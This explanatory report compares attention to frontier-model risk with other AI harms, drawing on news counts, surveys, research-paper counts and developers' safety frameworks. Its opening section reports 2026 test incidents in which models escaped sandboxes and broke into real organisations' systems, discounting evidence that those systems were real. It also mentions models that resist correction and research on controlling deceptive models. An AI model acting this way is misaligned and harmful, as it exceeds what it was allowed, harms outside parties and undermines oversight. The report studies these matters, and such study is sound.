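# AI risk discourse: comparing attention to frontier models with other sources of AI harm

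## What critics say is missing from talk about AI risk

Public and expert discussion of AI risk ranges from police facial recognition to the possibility that people lose control of machines more capable than themselves. Much of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, made by a few large developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Critics object that this focus leaves too little attention for harm caused by other AI systems, by the making of AI and by slow changes to society. Part of their complaint rests on values, but much of it is factual, and researchers can check it against counts of news articles, laws and recorded harms.

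### The warnings of 2026 and the replies

Critics have made the argument for several years. They renewed it forcefully in September 2026, after several developers disclosed over the summer that models under test had broken into real companies' systems.

OpenAI made the first disclosure on July 21, when it said that models had escaped their sandbox, the closed environment for the test, and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the exercise, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked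 another company* (2026) reported that Meta disclosed a similar case on August 6. It also reported that, in the same week, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, announced that agents in its own trials had engaged in sustained and potentially harmful activity against real people and organisations. Google had been one of the few large developers without such a disclosure until September 18, when it confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026).

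The significance of these break-ins is less clear than the headlines suggested. Anthropic told the models in its test prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In July the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September it had changed its assessment and judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning out of line with what the developer intended, because the models discounted evidence that the systems around them were real and continued their task even where it could cause harm. Anthropic had also found a fourth case, though a scan of roughly 481 million transcripts turned up no others as bad. It thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing the model to carry out a cyberattack. Scientific American described the disclosed damage from the Hugging Face intrusion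 as limited, but quoted Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, calling the incident an inflection point.

The heads of the laboratories sided with Saxe. In Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), published on September 3, OpenAI's chief executive expected companies to slow their releases so that controls could catch up. Three days later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called on the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to improve its models more slowly. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, all four of the biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that day. More than 1,000 AI workers added pressure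 by petitioning the US government, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). President Trump thought the concerns were exaggerated, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, and by September 16 ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) was describing a split over whether to coordinate a slowdown at all.

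Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which, as Amodei read it, a group of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei conceded that the incident hurt no one and did minimal economic damage, but worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable and equally misaligned group might be able to take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The case for slowing down therefore rests on a forecast of much greater harm than the incident caused.

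In a short video on September 14, *The AI risks being ignored*, the political scientist Ian Bremmer (2026) suggested that the risks dominating the headlines may not be the ones worth worrying about. On September 23, Jenny Domino, a doctoral candidate at Harvard Law School, and Jen Weedon, a researcher at Columbia University, complained in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that imagined catastrophes had dominated mainstream discussion for two weeks, and asked what AI was doing to people and their rights at that moment (Domino and Weedon 2026). Their deeper objection is to treating risk as a property of the model. They argue that this leaves responsibility for risk to the laboratories and the technical experts who evaluate their systems, and pushes questions of accountability and remedy to the margins. They point out that the press wrote of a rogue agent in the Hugging Face case, although an independent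 investigation described several human design decisions that contributed to the events.

That is a fair point about the press, but it applies less well to Anthropic's conduct. The company began with the operational failure, moved towards the models' behaviour only after further analysis, and still said in September that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, put the complaint more mildly in an interview with Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*. Mollick thinks people obviously should worry about an apocalypse, but that jobs, schools and health care need policy now. Mollick expects that a public fixed on the fear of extinction will be unable to talk about anything else. The harms on Mollick's list come largely from general-purpose models, the same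 kind of system Amodei and Pachocki wrote about. Their warnings also touch on such harms, with Amodei listing serious economic disruption among the risks and Pachocki mentioning extreme concentration of power.

Critics made many of the same arguments in 2023, when the UK government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and confined it to frontier models. Before the summit, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that existing systems were already causing harm through deepfakes and through discrimination in recruitment and public services. The government replied, Tech Monitor reported, that the severity of frontier risks and the pace of development justified the focus. The week after the summit, Marsh's *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, listed more harms: automated decisions about welfare,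 credit and policing; workers in Kenya paid less than about two dollars an hour to label traumatic material for ChatGPT; and a Google data centre in a drought-prone part of Chile. It also compared the €113 million that technology companies spent in a year on lobbying the EU with the roughly €2 million a year from one of the main philanthropic funds for European civil society groups working on AI. Defenders of the frontier focus had only forecasts to cite at the time, and Amodei now says that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models of the day could not act coherently in the world. By late 2026 the defenders could also cite some small incidents.

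### Terms

Some of the disagreement comes from loosely defined terms. In 2023, Tech Monitor defined a frontier model as any model larger or more powerful than those then available. No such model existed yet, so none could have harmed anyone, and the charge that talk about frontier models ignores present harm becomes true by definition. A more useful definition is a model that is among the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The frontier then moves, so anyone counting harms has to decide whether a model that was at the frontier on release still belongs there two years later. General-purpose AI, whether at the frontier or well behind it, can do many kinds of task, while a specialised system does one kind, such as matching faces, scoring insurance claims or designing proteins.

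Harm is damage that has occurred. A hazard is something that could cause harm, and risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a million deaths then has the same expected toll as a thousand certain deaths a year, though few people regard the two as equivalent. An AI incident is a case of actual harm that an AI system caused or helped to cause.

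The Hugging Face break-in shows why the distinction between harm, hazard and risk matters. It was a single incident that did little harm, and an incident database would give it one entry. Amodei is concerned about the hazard, a group of agents willing to attack outsiders, and the risk if such agents become more capable. A critic can call the harm trivial and a chief executive can call the risk enormous without contradicting each other.

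### Four distinctions

Participants also tend to merge four separate questions: whether the system is a frontier model or something else, whether the harm is present or future, whether it is catastrophic or diffuse, and who bears it. Catastrophic harm exceeds a stated, very high threshold, here a million deaths. Diffuse harm spreads thinly over many people or a long time, so no single event reveals it, though many harms are neither catastrophic nor diffuse.

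| Case | System | Time | Severity | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful arrest after a face match | Specialised | Present | Grave for one person | A suspect who never chose the system |
| Chatbot that fails a suicidal user | General-purpose, sometimes frontier | Present | Possibly fatal for one person | The user and the user's family |
| Protein-design tool that helps someone make a biological weapon | Specialised | Future | Possibly above a million deaths | The public at large |
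| Pollution from a data centre | Any system that runs there | Present | Mostly diffuse | People who live nearby |
| Loss of control of an advanced model | Frontier | Future, with small precursors in 2026 | Possibly above a million deaths | Potentially everyone |

The phrase "frontier risk" usually refers to cases like the last row, where the system is at the frontier and the harm is in the future and enormous in scale. The other rows differ from that pattern in different ways. A protein-design tool could contribute to a catastrophe while being far from the frontier of general-purpose AI, so people concerned about mass death have reason to look beyond the large laboratories. The chatbot may well be a frontier model, but its failures are already happening. Data-centre pollution does not come from anything a model does for a user, and the same building may serve a frontier model and an advertising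 system at different times of day.

The timing of a harm is also easy to confuse with its certainty. Present harms can be poorly documented, and researchers can test some future hazards in a laboratory today. Marsh's main concern in 2023 was who bears the harm, which is a separate question from how large it is. Marsh's examples involve people with very little power to protect themselves, find out what is happening or challenge a decision. Someone could think the total harm from automated welfare decisions is modest and still object to who bears it.

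### Four claims inside the complaint

When someone says that frontier models get too much attention, the sentence usually contains four claims, and they need different evidence.

The simplest criticism is that attention does not match harm. Testing it requires two measurements for each category of risk: its share of attention, meaning the part of a body of articles, papers or laws that addresses it, and its share of harm. The result depends on whether harm means harm that has occurred or harm that people expect. Talk about loss of control looks far out of proportion to the harm it has caused so far. Amodei could accept that result but deny that the attention is misplaced, since a warning is meant to come before the damage. Comparing shares would also miss part of what troubles Domino and Weedon, because an article that blames a rogue agent for a break-in would count the same as one that blames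 the design of the test.

Mollick's remark about stolen attention goes further by claiming displacement, meaning that attention to one risk reduces attention to another. A mismatch can exist without displacement, for instance if alarm about frontier models leads newspapers to print more about AI of every kind. A topic's falling share does not prove displacement either, because its share falls whenever the total grows faster than the topic does. Experiments can test this causal claim. Even Birtwistle, a critic of the Bletchley agenda, gave a reason to doubt it, saying that practical measures such as testing before release can address hypothetical risks and also protect people now.

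A third claim is that rules written for frontier models leave other harms uncovered. Some of these rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, which a face-matching system is unlikely to reach. But a harm that these rules omit is uncovered only if discrimination law, product safety law and the rules of police procedure do not cover it either. While the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, Marsh praised the draft for sorting systems by their use, with stricter standards for fields such as transport and welfare.

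The last claim is that priorities should change, which a count alone cannot settle. It also depends on what an extra hour or euro would achieve and how to weigh different kinds of harm. A person could accept the mismatch, the displacement and the legal gap and still put frontier models first, because a catastrophe may be irreversible and the time to prevent it short. Pachocki calls getting through the next period of AI progress by far the most urgent of OpenAI's aims. Someone who doubts all three claims could still want more work on everyday systems because their harms cost little to prevent. People also disagree about which area is neglected. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary in 2023, defended the summit by saying that nobody had yet done in-depth work solely on the frontier. Marsh replied that many well-resourced organisations were doing exactly that.

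### The MIT AI Risk Repository

Comparing attention with harm requires a common list of categories. The list researchers have adopted most readily is the MIT AI Risk Repository, which Peter Slattery and colleagues first published in 2024. They extracted every risk named in existing classifications of AI risk, which they call frameworks. The repository has grown to 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks.

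The repository's causal taxonomy classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it is caused before or after deployment. Its domain taxonomy sorts risks by type of harm into 7 domains and 24 subdomains.

| Domain | Subdomains, in brief |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
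| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; attacks on AI systems |
| Misinformation | False information; pollution of the information ecosystem |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance; cyberattacks and weapons; fraud and manipulation |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Concentration of power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
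| AI system safety, failures and limitations | Goals in conflict with human ones; dangerous capabilities; lack of robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks |

None of these domains matches "frontier risk". The AI system safety domain includes loss of control, but it also includes lack of robustness, where a coder might reasonably put a face-matching system that fails in poor light. A terrorist who used a frontier model to design a weapon would fall under malicious actors, along with people who run scams with cheap voice-cloning software. An analyst who used the safety domain as a stand-in for frontier risk would therefore include the face-matching system and miss the weapon. The chatbot that fails a suicidal user could go under human-computer interaction or toxic content, depending on whether the coder looks at the user's reliance on it or at its words.

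The number of entries for a risk records how often the frameworks name it, so a risk that many of them repeat has many entries whether or not it has ever hurt anyone. Domino and Weedon warn that institutions build taxonomies for their own purposes. A database assembled from 74 taxonomies reflects those purposes too.

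## How to measure news coverage and public concern

An analyst with a list of harm categories can count how often the news mentions each one. The analyst chooses outlets and dates, finds the articles about AI, extracts the harms each article describes, sorts them into the categories, checks the sorting against human readers' judgments, and reports each category as a share of a stated total. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) followed these steps in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, using the seven domains of the MIT taxonomy as categories. They published enough detail to show how much each step affects the result.

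### From a search to a share

The researchers selected articles published from January 2022 to October 2024 on English-language news sites in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They searched GDELT, a free index of the world's online news, for 40 terms. They took 31 of the terms from common phrases in New York Times articles about AI and the other nine from news reports of AI failures. The list includes "facial recognition" and "predictive policing" as well as "ChatGPT", so the search finds stories about specialised systems even when the stories never use the word "AI".

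The search returned 921,057 links, of which 178,172 led to sites on an established list of news outlets. The researchers' software could download the text of 31,252 of those articles, or 17.5%. The rest were no longer online or were behind a paywall or sign-up page.

Search terms also catch articles that barely mention AI. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, collected 48,201 articles from 12 outlets by searching for "artificial intelligence" or "AI", a search that also matched stories about Air India. Only 8,924 of the articles, fewer than one in five, had AI among their three main topics. Adding words for danger to the search doesn't solve the problem. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) describes an article that matched both "threat" and "artificial intelligence", but the threats were government actions against universities, and MIT mentioned AI only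 in passing.

Allaham and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to identify 20,935 articles that described an effect of an AI system on people, organisations or society. The model then listed the negative effects in each article, finding 36,793 across 12,385 articles, and assigned each effect to a domain.

The researchers compared the model's work with their own reading. Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision, the fraction of the model's picks that are right, with recall, the fraction of the true cases that the model finds:

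F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On samples of 300, GPT-4o scored 0.82 out of 1 at spotting articles that describe an effect. It averaged 0.90 at sorting harms into domains, ranging from 0.76 for human-computer interaction to 1.00 for system safety. The researchers also read the lists of harms for 50 articles and were satisfied with 48. They found an effect in 77% of their sample articles, while the model found one in only 67% of the full set, so it may have missed some.

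The last choice is the denominator. Allaham and colleagues divided the number of articles that report at least one harm in a domain by the number that report any harm from AI. Across the six countries, 1,150 articles described a harm from human-computer interaction, such as overreliance on a chatbot. That is 9.3% of the articles that report harm, but 3.7% of all the articles downloaded. Both figures are correct, but readers need to know the denominator to interpret them.

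Shares of this kind also add up to more than 100%, because an article on deepfakes and job losses counts towards both misuse and socioeconomic harm. In the US sample the shares total about 152%, so the average article covers about one and a half domains. Dividing by the total number of mentions instead, with one mention for each domain an article covers, gives shares that sum to 100%.

| Domain | Share of US articles that report harm | Share of all mentions in those articles |
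|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 37.3% | 24.6% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 31.1% | 20.5% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20.2% | 13.3% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 20.0% | 13.2% |
| Misinformation | 19.5% | 12.9% |
| Privacy and security | 14.4% | 9.5% |
| Human-computer interaction | 9.2% | 6.0% |

### Coverage up to October 2024

Socioeconomic and environmental harm, which includes job losses, was the most covered type of harm in the United States. System safety appeared in a fifth of the articles, and only some of those were about loss of control. These figures don't fit the idea that fear of losing control of AI dominated the news. Left-leaning US outlets tended to write about failures such as ChatGPT's easily broken guardrails, while right-leaning outlets tended to write about extinction and loss of control.

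*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is a second count by the same team, covering 27 countries over the same period. The team used a different taxonomy and added a category for existential risks, which includes extinction, loss of control and AI that works against human interests. Existential risks appeared in 7.24% of the 16,312 articles that reported harm. Societal risks, such as job losses and election manipulation, appeared in 50.6%, and legal and rights-related risks, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, in 32.9%.

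The classifier was much weaker this time, with an average F1 of 0.60, so the researchers reported only the categories in which it found at least 70% of the true cases. Multiplying the observed share by precision and dividing by recall gives a rough correction. If precision were 0.65 and recall 0.75, for example, the 7.24% would become about 6.3%. An error of that size could change the order of the smaller categories but could not close the gap between existential and societal risks.

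The critics have a better case on the environment. Environmental risks appeared in 1.86% of the articles, about a quarter of the share that mentioned existential risks. Allaham and colleagues were puzzled that there was so little coverage, given how contested climate policy was.

Comparisons between countries are less reliable. In the six-country study, 44.6% of South African articles that reported harm covered socioeconomic or environmental harm, against 25.1% of Israeli ones. The share covering misuse ranged from 31.1% in the United States to 38.6% in Australia. But South Africa contributed only 206 articles, 72% of them from the Daily Maverick, and Israel only 266, 71% of them from the Jerusalem Post, so the difference between the two countries largely reflects the difference between two newspapers. In the US sample, Forbes, Fortune, Business Insider and CNBC supplied 30% of the articles,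 which may help to explain why economic harm came first.

US outlets' political leaning affected which subjects they covered and, even more, what they said about them. Allaham and colleagues used a media-rating site to sort the outlets by leaning. Discrimination and toxicity appeared in 36.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 24.9% from left-leaning ones, but the two groups raised different concerns. Right-leaning outlets complained that Google's Gemini had portrayed the founding fathers as people of colour and that chatbots were biased against conservatives. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage algorithms that discriminated against applicants of colour and about a pregnant woman whom police arrested after a false face match. Right-leaning outlets also covered socioeconomic and environmental harm less, at 25.7% against 36.7% for left-leaning outlets.

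A count of negative AI stories also needs a baseline, because some outlets' coverage is negative whatever the subject. Piper and Pearman compared outlets in North America with outlets in China, India and the Middle East, using articles up to September 2024. They estimated that 33.1% of North American articles about AI were negative, far more than in the other regions. But the figure was 40.8% for North American articles that mentioned AI only in passing or by accident. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for this general negativity, the gap in cautionary messages about AI between North America and the other regions fell from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0, so most of the gap was associated with the negative tone of North American news in general.

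The missing articles limit the six-country result more than the classifier does. Allaham and colleagues could read fewer than one in five of the articles they found, and outlets that charge readers may well cover AI differently from free ones. We can't tell the direction of any difference from the free articles alone. The sample also leaves out television, gives a short item the same weight as a front-page story, and ends in October 2024, nearly two years before the break-ins and the calls for a slowdown.

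### Counts from 2025 and 2026

There is less evidence from recent years. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a study of three prominent US dailies, found that they emphasised everyday uses and current impacts over speculative futures. The broadest recent count is *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), from CARMA, a company that measures media coverage for public relations clients. It analysed 6,006 articles published between January and June 2026 by 500 large outlets in 45 markets, and found about twice as many mentions of opportunities as of risks. AI as an existential threat was one of the 16 storylines CARMA tracked, but it was not among the leading four, which were productivity, the need for guardrails, AI as a trusted partner and the arms race between countries.

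Sanchis reports no check of the sorting against human readers, so these figures deserve less trust than those of Allaham and colleagues. The figures also depend heavily on the list of categories. Job losses made up 20% of the coverage when CARMA sorted it into eight risks. In a separate breakdown of objections to AI into eleven categories, job losses made up 13%, while a vague heading of "ethical concerns" made up 32%. Comparisons over time are also difficult. The share of risks among all mentions of risks and opportunities rose from 28% in 2025 to 33% in the first half of 2026, but CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* gives the 2025 sample as 12,000 articles from 37 markets, so some of the change may come from the countries added since then.

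The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards in the news that counts events rather than articles. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that software groups articles about the same event together. This is sensible for tracking incidents but misleading as a measure of attention, because each additional article about an event still takes up readers' time. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts these reports into 14 themes and finds that some themes' share of coverage rose while others' fell.

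We found no count of September 2026 coverage by type of risk, only commentators' impressions. In *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, Bonilla (2026) called the laboratories' warnings the consensus top story on the evening news of the three big US networks. Bonilla, who writes for the conservative media watchdog NewsBusters, thought ABC and NBC were spreading hysteria. A week later, in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, Linehan (2026) complained in The Irish Times that media coverage of the debate left people short of answers.

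Domino and Weedon may therefore be right that imagined catastrophes dominated mainstream discussion for two weeks, even if their share over the whole year was low. If existential risks appeared in 7% of articles about AI harm in fifty weeks of the year and in 50% during the other two, and every week had the same number of articles, the share for the year would be just under 9%. Coverage probably surged in those two weeks, which would push the annual share higher, but that figure could still obscure how prominent existential risks were at the peak. An analyst should report the share during the peak weeks as well as the share for the year.

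### What people say they worry about

News coverage is what outlets publish, and public concern is what people say they worry about. Researchers measure concern with surveys, and the form of the question can change how people's worries rank.

The way a survey asks about risks can change how they rank. If 100 people are asked to rate three risks separately, all 100 might call fraud serious, 70 might say the same of job losses and 40 of extinction. If the same people are then asked for their single greatest worry, 50 might choose job losses, 40 extinction and only ten fraud, because most of them worry about fraud but worry more about something else. Extinction has moved from last place to second and fraud from first to last, although nobody has changed their mind. An open question, with no list to choose from, can produce yet another order, since people tend to name whatever comes to mind first,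 which is often something recently in the news.

In the same project, Sanchis asked people in 19 countries which of CARMA's eight risks they considered serious, and let them select as many as they wanted. The coverage shares sum to about 100%, but the survey percentages sum to 303% because the average person selected about three risks. The last column below shows each survey percentage divided by 3.03, which makes it comparable with the coverage shares.

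| Risk | Share of risk coverage | People who call it serious | Share of all selections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime, hacking and fraud | 18% | 51% | 17% |
| Misinformation and deepfakes | 19% | 46% | 15% |
| Job losses | 20% | 45% | 15% |
| Loss of privacy and surveillance | 15% | 43% | 14% |
| AI beyond human oversight | 13% | 40% | 13% |
| Autonomous weapons | 8% | 36% | 12% |
| Help with biological, chemical or other dangerous materials | 1% | 22% | 7% |
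| Bias and discrimination | 5% | 20% | 7% |

On the common basis, AI beyond human oversight received equal shares of coverage and public concern, though comparing its 13% of coverage with the 40% of people worried about it could make it look as if journalists ignored it. The clearest mismatch was for help with dangerous materials, the risk most closely tied to mass death, which received far less coverage than concern. So in the first half of 2026, before the summer's disclosures, the news gave catastrophic risks no more room than public concern would suggest, and if anything less. This result is only approximate because people's selections don't measure how strongly they feel, and most of the national samples had just 300 people.

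Different forms of question are easily confused, even in Sanchis' own summary. Respondents could select several risks they considered serious. Among people under 20, 63% selected job losses and 60% selected each of the next two risks on the list, but the summary describes the 63% as the proportion who identified job losses as AI's greatest risk. When all respondents chose the one emotion they felt most strongly about AI, only 20% chose fear and concern, fewer than chose trust or excitement. A journalist could use this survey to write either that half the world fears AI crime or that four in five people are not mainly afraid of AI.

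A survey also cannot measure worries that are missing from its list of options. None of CARMA's eight options mentions electricity bills, pollution or children who confide in chatbots. Laziness is missing too, though it was the most common concern in a 2025 Harvard-Gallup study that Sanchis cites, in which 79% of young American adults said that AI makes people lazier.

Electricity is a notable omission. According to Fortune (2026), a Reuters/Ipsos survey found that 77% of respondents were worried about rising electricity rates, and 64% did not think building data centres rapidly was a good thing. This doesn't prove that Americans fear their electricity bills more than cybercrime, which 51% selected in CARMA's survey, because people readily say they are worried when asked about a single problem. The trend in opinion on data centres is more informative. Three separate trackers found that it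 shifted from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026, half a year before the laboratories' warnings.

### AI in the 2026 midterms

Campaign topics can be used to check poll results because they don't depend on a pollster's list of issues. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, a November review by the law firm WilmerHale, describes how candidates of both parties in that month's US elections campaigned on job losses, utility bills blamed on data centres and children's use of chatbots. They did so within two months of the most prominent warnings about losing control of AI, which suggests that the public had not been hearing only about extinction.

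Two of the three subjects barely appear in the older news counts. Harms from human-computer interaction, which include emotional dependence on chatbots, had the smallest share of coverage in the six-country study. Environmental harms, which include data centres' energy use, had the smallest share in the 27-country study. Either coverage changed after October 2024, or a subject can matter to voters without getting much national news coverage, for example because households see their electricity costs on their bills.

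Campaign themes show what politicians expected to win votes, which is only indirect evidence of what voters had heard or how much they cared. In its November analysis *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, the AI policy publication Transformer judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that campaign groups favouring AI safety did well, while those backed by the AI industry did poorly.

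## How to measure what researchers and developers examine

News coverage and polls show what the public hears and worries about. To find out what specialists work on, an analyst can count the papers researchers publish, the tests developers report when they release a model, the risks they name in their safety frameworks, and the money funders spend. These counts measure effort, but they don't show how experts would rank the risks or what companies tell their investors.

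### Papers

Researchers count papers much as they count news articles, usually from titles and abstracts. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities. With the help of an OpenAI model, the team classed 1,178 of them, about one in eight, as work on safety or reliability. Many papers have authors at several institutions, so the team divided each paper among the institutions according to their share of its authors. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper.

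On this basis, 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities' were about safety and reliability. The companies concentrated on alignment training and testing before release. Universities did most of the work on bias. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers addressed any of eight areas that the team considers high-risk once a model is in use, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. None covered addiction to chatbots or the relationships people form with them.

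The 4% and 6% figures are less reliable than they look. The team found these papers by keyword, and its list for medicine had only "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so the search could miss a paper about diagnosing patients. Both figures are also shares of all generative AI papers, most of which have nothing to do with risk. A rough calculation from the team's table suggests that the eight areas account for about a sixth of the safety papers. That is still a small share for medicine, finance, misinformation and the other areas combined, but it is well above 4%. Companies also don't publish everything they study. Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, perhaps because the company began withholding work for competitive reasons.

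Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, asked how much safety research is about existential risk. They searched two large indexes of mostly peer-reviewed work, followed the citations of 11 influential papers, and screened 2,783 candidates down to 383. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, for example a classifier that fails on corrupted images or learns from wrongly labelled data. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, which covered systems that resist correction and included the handful of papers about extinction. Most of this work is ordinary reliability engineering. But "robust" was one of only three safety terms in the search, which favoured reliability research, and the search closed on November 1, 2023. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also note that they excluded online forums and much of the output of AI companies, where a good deal of the work on catastrophic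 risk appears.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) is a larger count that runs to the end of 2025. It used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of that year's papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. This was slightly more than the 1,213 papers (6.0%) in 2025 on AI ethics, the study of harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

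Silva argues that the growing field of AI safety overlooks people, and Black people in particular. Only 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and none of the 2,182 safety papers mentions Black communities by name. Some of this follows from the study's definitions, which count bias in language models as ethics unless a paper treats it mainly as a frontier-safety problem. Silva acknowledges this and adds a check that doesn't depend on the labels. Three ethics conferences published 2.5% of all the papers but 55% of the 254 that focused on race.

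In the same data, few safety papers focus directly on catastrophic risks. Three topics make up 72% of safety papers: interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses), and alignment training. Only 28 papers in six years, or 1.3% of safety papers, were mainly about controlling untrustworthy models, deception by models, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. That figure is a minimum for work motivated by catastrophic risks, because the classifier recorded each paper's topic rather than its author's motive, and many people study interpretability because they fear losing control of advanced models.

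Other definitions of "AI safety research" give very different totals, so any quoted share needs its definition alongside it. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) puts safety at about 12% of papers at leading conferences in 2025, nearly twice Silva's figure, but it includes hate speech, discrimination and factual errors in safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles with a US author for 2019 to 2024 and gives the US share as 21%, which implies a world total of around 56,000.

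Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, Chalkidis and Søgaard found ten on threats to users' thinking or mental health and none on deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising because a chatbot does the work. Both sides of the argument tend to miss this gap. Factual errors and discrimination were the most common topics, well ahead of malicious use. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest the gap exists partly because a toxic sentence is easier to spot and label than dependence, which builds up over many conversations.

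### Tests reported at release

Papers reveal little about what developers check before they release a model to the public. Developers usually publish a report with each release, often called a model card or system card. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) covers 186 of these reports and 248 sources published after release, most of them by outsiders. It scores each report or other source from 0 to 3 on each of seven kinds of social impact. A vague mention scores 1, a result with little explanation of the method scores 2, and a result with enough detail to interpret it scores 3.

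Developers averaged 0.77 and outside evaluators 2.64. Part of that gap probably comes from the method. The team found outside studies by searching for each impact, so nearly all of them included information about that impact, whereas a developer's report scored zero for every impact it left out.

The trend among developers is more telling. The table averages the team's quarterly scores, weighted by the number of models released in each quarter.

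| Impact | 2022 (17 models) | January to September 2025 (47 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental costs | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Financial costs | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Data and content-moderation labour | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Privacy | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The sample has only seventeen models, and the mix of developers changed over the period. But Reuel and colleagues also found declines between successive models from the same company, including Meta, Google and Anthropic. Environmental reporting fell sharply even though companies had shown they could do it. One developer told the team that "the environment has become a touchy subject", so companies report nothing rather than look bad. Another said that companies tend to run only evaluations that help sell the product, affect business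 metrics or satisfy a regulator.

Only 8% of developers' release reports mention the workers who label data and moderate content. Outsiders can't supply the missing information, because only the developer knows how many workers it used, where, and on what terms. Outsiders do, however, test models for bias and hateful content, often in more detail than the developers do.

Reuel and colleagues' scores show that developers report little on social impacts, but they don't establish that developers test for catastrophe instead. The study excluded evaluations that developers run with bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, because those cover subjects like biosecurity, so it doesn't show whether developers report more on weapons or loss of control. Chalkidis and Søgaard come closer to a comparison, with a keyword search of the technical documents for seven families of models from 2022 to 2025.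 Discrimination and hate speech appeared from the beginning, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction appeared more in the last two years, and deskilling and addiction barely appeared. However, a passing mention counts as much as a month of testing in a keyword search.

### Risks named in safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a developer's public plan for handling the most severe risks from its models. It lists dangerous capabilities and what the company will do once a model has them. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a model's ability to significantly help people, such as those with an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic promises to maintain protections for models past that threshold, including software to block dangerous requests.

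OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* work in a similar way, and the three overlap heavily.

| Developer | Risks in the framework | What the company handles elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned systems in high-stakes settings; automated research in fields such as AI, energy and weapons | Other concerns, through its usage policy and research on societal impacts |
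| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Persuasion, through rules for model behaviour, limits on political use and investigations of misuse |
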